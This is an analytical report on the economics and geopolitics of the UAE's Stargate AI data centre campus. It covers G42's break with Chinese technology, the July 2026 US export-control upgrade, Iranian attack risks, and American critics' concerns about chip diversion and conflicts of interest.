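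But the money that Abu Dhabi can invest patiently could earn more elsewhere, and some of its money already has. MGX has bought stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and its unrealised gain on Anthropic alone is about $20 billion. MGX has not sold the shares, so their value could fall again, but the gain equals about 11 years of the lease income that a gigawatt would bring in if tenants owned the chips. More investment may follow. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reported that funds in the region were discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20–30 billion.

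MGX has also invested in data centres abroad. According to CSIS, MGX launched a fund in 2024 with Microsoft, BlackRock and Global Infrastructure Partners, which started with $30 billion of equity and could invest $100 billion including borrowing. In October 2025 MGX and its partners agreed to buy the American company Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. Aligned had more than 5 GW of capacity running or planned in the Americas, about as much as the whole Abu Dhabi campus is meant to have.

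Owning shares in AI companies and hosting their computers are separate investments. Anthropic's shares can rise without any servers in the Gulf, and Microsoft could fill data centres in Abu Dhabi even if MGX owned no AI shares. Both investments would suffer if demand for AI fell. A war in the Gulf would directly hurt only the hosting, and Aligned's sites are out of range of Iranian missiles.

Financial return is therefore a poor explanation for the campus. A government that wanted only a return could keep buying shares and foreign data centres, which have done well so far and need no new power stations in Abu Dhabi. Building at home makes more sense if the government also wants chips on its own soil, or wants American companies to have something to lose there.

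### Does the location still help?

Xiao's figure of nearly four billion potential users roughly matches a statement by the U.S. Department of Commerce that nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 km of the UAE. Light in an optical fibre covers that distance and back in about 32 milliseconds, while a round trip between Virginia and Mumbai takes around 130 milliseconds. That difference of about a tenth of a second matters for live speech or for controlling a machine, but hardly anyone would notice it with a chatbot that takes several seconds to write an answer or an AI agent that works for an hour.

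Data also travels by longer and less reliable routes than a map suggests. Much of the Gulf's traffic with Europe goes through cables in the Red Sea, and when several of them broke in September 2025, internet connections in the UAE slowed. Within the country, Dubai is better connected than Abu Dhabi. The Gulf association credits Dubai with the cable landing stations and internet exchanges, and Abu Dhabi with the cheaper power. Location probably helps most with governments that want their data stored nearby, or customers who can't get enough computing power elsewhere.

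The Iran war, which began in February 2026, exposed a much larger disadvantage, the risk of military attack. Iran retaliated for US and Israeli air strikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

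In April Iran's armed forces issued a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. The video included a map of the site, whose location was not publicly known. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. Being close to the base may give the data centre better air defence, but it also puts it next to a target for Iran.

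Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus. Four of them said the single site would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as military data. The country's mountains are in the north and north-east, in emirates such as Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Three sources said the new design included interceptors and jamming equipment against drones and missiles. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect costs and timing.

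G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that its details were under "continuous review" for security and resilience. It did not deny the redesign. Its statement is compatible with the reported changes, because two of the people who described them also expected the first phase to go ahead at its current site, with some added protection. Most of the changes concern the other 4 GW, where G42 has much less existing work to undo.

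Splitting the campus across several sites would suit inference better than training, which needs the chips to exchange data constantly. Each site would need its own grid connection, backup power and guards. Splitting it would also lose some of the convenience of having one big plot of land beside one big power supply, which was part of the original attraction.

American tenants can partly protect themselves by moving work to data centres in other countries when one site fails. Abu Dhabi can't move its buildings, so tenants may ask it to accept lower rent or to cover the losses from an attack. Reinforcing the buildings will also cost money. If it added only 10% to their price, the extra $800 million to $1 billion per gigawatt would cancel three or four years of savings from power that was 3 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper.

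## Why did the UAE choose American AI technology over Chinese?

Abu Dhabi wanted to buy American technology because American companies design the best AI chips. A rich customer would normally deal with both American and Chinese suppliers, but export controls let Washington decide who abroad may buy the chips. US officials made access depend on a break with China, so G42 had to stop buying Chinese technology.

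Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, announced the choice in December 2023. "We cannot work with both sides," he told the Financial Times. Fortune reported that G42 would phase out equipment from Huawei, a Chinese technology company that the US government has blacklisted. Xiao also said that Chinese companies were "not leaders in this domain".

The UAE had a Chinese alternative. In late 2023 the Biden administration extended its export controls, effectively barring Nvidia's best chips from the UAE and Saudi Arabia. According to *Trump's AI thaw*, an analysis by the European think tank ECFR, Chinese companies then offered Gulf states AI platforms with few or no limits on their use.

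Omar Al Olama, the AI minister, also favored the United States. *'Selective' UAE courting US, not China, on AI* (Harris, 2024) quotes him as saying that the UAE had to be "selective of who we work with" in AI and that he expected "complete alignment" with the United States.

UAE officials privately told CSIS researchers in late 2024 that they were willing to stop using and investing in Chinese AI technology mainly because American technology was ahead. "We put all our eggs in one basket working with the U.S.," one strategist said. A top-level official said the break was limited to sensitive technology, an "isolated part of our economy".

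These officials were talking to Americans and had good reason to sound loyal. The UAE embassy in Washington helped arrange the visit and suggested people to meet, and the UAE government paid for some visitors' travel and accommodation, though it had no say in the paper. But the reason the officials gave implies that they might reconsider if China caught up, which makes it more believable than a declaration of friendship.

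Switching completely to Chinese technology would be difficult for now, because G42 would need a Chinese supplier with enough chips to fill a campus of several gigawatts. CSIS found that US controls limited both the quality and the quantity of the chips China could make. G42 also would not need Chinese chips to use a better Chinese model, because it can run Chinese models on American chips. In September 2025, G42 and Abu Dhabi's AI university released K2 Think, a model they built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and ran on chips from the American company Cerebras.

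### What did G42 give up, and what did it get?

A G42 representative told CSIS that in November 2023 the company sold its passive stakes in the Chinese firms xFusion, Honor and ByteDance, which owns TikTok. G42 also scrapped Chinese hardware that it valued at $1.7–2 billion. The real loss was smaller because, as one representative admitted, much of the equipment had already depreciated heavily. Microsoft officials corroborated the removal, saying their own staff had seen Huawei equipment being stripped out.

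Other statements by G42 are less convincing. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UAE's G42 to Pare Back China Presence* reports the company's claim that its strategy since 2022 had been not to engage with Chinese companies. That is hard to reconcile with the stakes G42 still held in late 2023, or with Xiao's announcement that December.

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the deal a "positive development" because it replaced Huawei with Microsoft. G42 needed a partner that Washington trusted with chips, and the money probably mattered less. Its executives told CSIS that they had originally wanted only a partnership, and the investment was smaller than the value G42 put on the hardware it threw away. Later that year the US government reportedly approved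 exports of Nvidia's H100s to a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE.

G42 waited much longer for chips of its own. In a May 2025 framework with the US, the UAE promised to match investment in its data centres with investment in American ones. In October 2025 the US government approved chip exports to the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. G42 got its approval a month later, almost two years after Xiao announced the break with China.

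The UAE's relationship with the US became closer in 2026. In January the UAE joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips and AI. In February G42 built monitoring to US specifications into its data centres, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. By May the first shipment of chips had arrived.

If the promise of matching investment means Abu Dhabi must invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar it invests at home, the first gigawatt would require another $37.9 billion, based on Epoch AI's cost estimate. But MGX was already buying American data centres, so Abu Dhabi wanted to spend some of this money anyway.

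### What did the July 2026 export rule change?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, used to place the UAE in country groups D:3 and D:4, which restrict exports relevant to chemical and biological weapons and to missiles. An Emirati official had complained to CSIS about being "grouped with our crazy neighbors". On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE to the more favorable group A:5, alongside traditional US allies in Europe and Asia.

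The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* still requires a licence for advanced chips bound for the UAE unless the recipient and all end users are on an approved list. BIS does not enforce this requirement for the other countries in A:5. Some coverage, such as Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026), gave the impression that licensing had ended.

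| Recipient in the UAE | Licence needed for advanced chips? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
| G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 | No | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | No expiry date |
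| MGX | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| All other companies | Yes | May apply to join the list |

BIS expects the whole rule to save only about 50 licence applications a year, but the change is large for the companies on the list. Eastland and King reported in *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales* that these companies can buy as many chips as they like. G42's November 2025 approval was limited to the equivalent of 35,000 chips.

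G42 has this freedom for only nine months. If it and Core42 have not "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they must apply to stay on the list. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that BIS did not define the phrase. American ownership is not strictly required, because G42 could apply as an Emirati company. The Commerce Secretary would then have 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. But G42 seems to be taking the American option seriously. The Next Web cites a Bloomberg report that G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies.

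If G42's approval lapsed, OpenAI and Oracle could still bring new chips to Stargate UAE. The campus could keep growing, but G42 might get only a landlord's share of the income.

BIS gave mainly military and commercial reasons for the upgrade. The UAE had been a Major Defense Partner of the United States since September 2024, had invested heavily there, and had supported Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. BIS also praised the UAE's controls on sensitive exports. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) adds that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investment, but does not mention any new step away from China.

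### Is the UAE aligned with Washington, or hedging?

The UAE has largely stopped hedging between the United States and China in AI chips, but in most other areas it still keeps useful ties with both so as not to depend on either. One top government strategist told CSIS that a complete break with China was "anathema" to Emirati policymakers. China was the UAE's largest trading partner, and their non-oil trade reached $82 billion in 2023, up 34% in two years. In July 2024 the two countries' air forces trained together in Xinjiang, two months before Washington made the UAE a Major Defense Partner.

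Even within AI, the break with China may be incomplete. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that G42's Chinese holdings had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees. CSIS called this more of a reorganisation than a true divestment, which is fair, since the shares remained under his oversight. But a passive stake in a Chinese company such as ByteDance does not give that company access to G42's chips, so the transfer is better evidence that Abu Dhabi defined the break narrowly than that any technology leaked.

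Huawei's work with e&, the state telecoms company, is more worrying because it involves equipment. In February 2024 they agreed to cooperate on energy-efficient networks, including in data centres. At the time e& owned 40% of Khazna, which was building data centres for Microsoft and would house restricted American chips.

That overlap has been ending since February 2025, when e& announced the sale of its Khazna stake. The sale, the new monitoring and the UAE's membership of Pax Silica make the separation in AI more credible than it was when CSIS published its paper. There is less sign of change elsewhere. *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a 2025 Reuters report carried by KSL, noted that Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were still present in the country. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found "no visible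 concessions" on China or Russia in return for the July upgrade.

An Emirati official had told CSIS that the government hesitated to decouple further from China because Washington offered no clear path to a better country status. The UAE now has that status. If e& keeps working with Huawei, the more likely explanation is that Abu Dhabi never intended its break with Chinese technology to go much beyond AI.

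Abu Dhabi is also keeping some options in Europe. MGX recently put more money into a Paris data centre project with Mistral, the French AI developer. Leber and colleagues interpret this as interest in technology outside the American and Chinese camps. But the project offers little independence from American chips, because Nvidia is a partner in it.

### What do American critics object to?

Many critics fear that China will get the chips, either by smuggling them out of the UAE or by renting them over the internet. In early 2025, one unnamed source told Reuters that organised smugglers were moving AI chips to China from several countries, including the UAE. But inspectors could count chips on a guarded campus more easily than chips passing through a trading port.

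Remote access is harder to police because the chips never leave the building. Leber and colleagues point out that Washington had limited Chinese access through conditions in export licences, but those conditions no longer apply to companies that don't need a licence. Eastland and King reported that Chris McGuire, a former official in the Trump and Biden administrations, warned that the UAE would become "a backdoor for China".

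BIS's separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply to the companies on the list. G42 points to its compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, which was developed under US guidelines and approved by the Commerce Department, according to Inc. Arabia's *The UAE's G42 Receives US Approval for Advanced Artificial Intelligence Chip Exports*. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, dismissed commentary on the July rule as "inaccurate". The UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, welcomed the rule as a continuation of decades of cooperation.

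CSIS researchers toured one of G42's data centres and thought its security looked consistent with normal commercial practice. They doubted such measures would be enough against a state like China, whether in Abu Dhabi or the United States. G42 has a strong incentive to be careful until April, because BIS will consider its compliance record if it applies to stay on the list. But this incentive is weaker than a licence condition and may not last.

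McGuire also expects the exports to worsen the shortage of AI chips in the United States. BIS says the rule will not compromise the American buildout. The UAE's matching investment can pay for more data centres in the United States, but it does not produce more chips for them.

Another objection concerns President Trump's family. Days before his inauguration in January 2025, an investment company backed by Sheikh Tahnoun agreed to buy 49% of the family's cryptocurrency business, World Liberty Financial, for $500 million, the Wall Street Journal reported a year later. A report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee lists at least 10 policy actions since then that benefited the UAE, and raises the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. MGX also used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump admin export rule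 benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) links the Binance investment to the July rule's promise of favourable treatment for MGX.

The White House has said that the president's assets are in a trust managed by his children and that he has no conflict of interest. The timing does not prove that the UAE bought a change of policy, because Washington was already moving in this direction. Before the World Liberty deal, the Biden administration had approved chips for the Microsoft site and upgraded the defence relationship. But it had moved much more cautiously, and BIS gave no specific reason for favouring MGX. Outsiders cannot rule out a private motive as long as the president's family profits from Emirati money.

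The suspicion is also a problem for Abu Dhabi. Leber and colleagues think the July decision may be vulnerable if Washington's leadership changes, and a new administration would find it easier to reverse a policy that looked like a personal favour.

### What does alignment cost Abu Dhabi?

The main drawback of choosing American technology is that the UAE depends on a government whose policy keeps changing. Washington tightened its export controls in 2023, loosened them in 2026, and could tighten them again. "As a partner we need stability," one Emirati official told CSIS. If the controls were tightened, chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working for a while, but G42 would need US permission to replace them.

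Selling a majority of G42 to American owners would make its access to chips more secure, but Abu Dhabi would lose much of its control over the company. The new owners would take most of the profit, and US authorities would have more power over G42. A sale might still be worthwhile if Abu Dhabi mainly wanted data centres on its soil, but it would make much less sense if the aim was a national champion.

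Choosing American technology also limits what Abu Dhabi can do with it abroad. CSIS cites a report that the Microsoft deal bars G42 from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance and requires it to ask Microsoft before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries. If similar terms cover the digital embassies, Abu Dhabi will need American consent to gain some of the influence it hopes to get from them. A G42 executive also complained to CSIS that compliance had made G42's costs "too high" and was driving customers to less strict competitors.

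Hosting American companies also carries a physical risk, as Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres showed. Choosing Huawei might have made the data centres less likely targets, because China buys most of Iran's oil and Tehran would have had a reason to spare Chinese property. But it would not have kept the UAE out of the war, since the country had hosted American forces long before it had any AI chips.

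The same war improved Abu Dhabi's access to chips, since BIS cited the UAE's support against Iran when it loosened the controls. American companies with servers in the UAE may also press Washington to defend the country, though their presence did not deter Iran in March.
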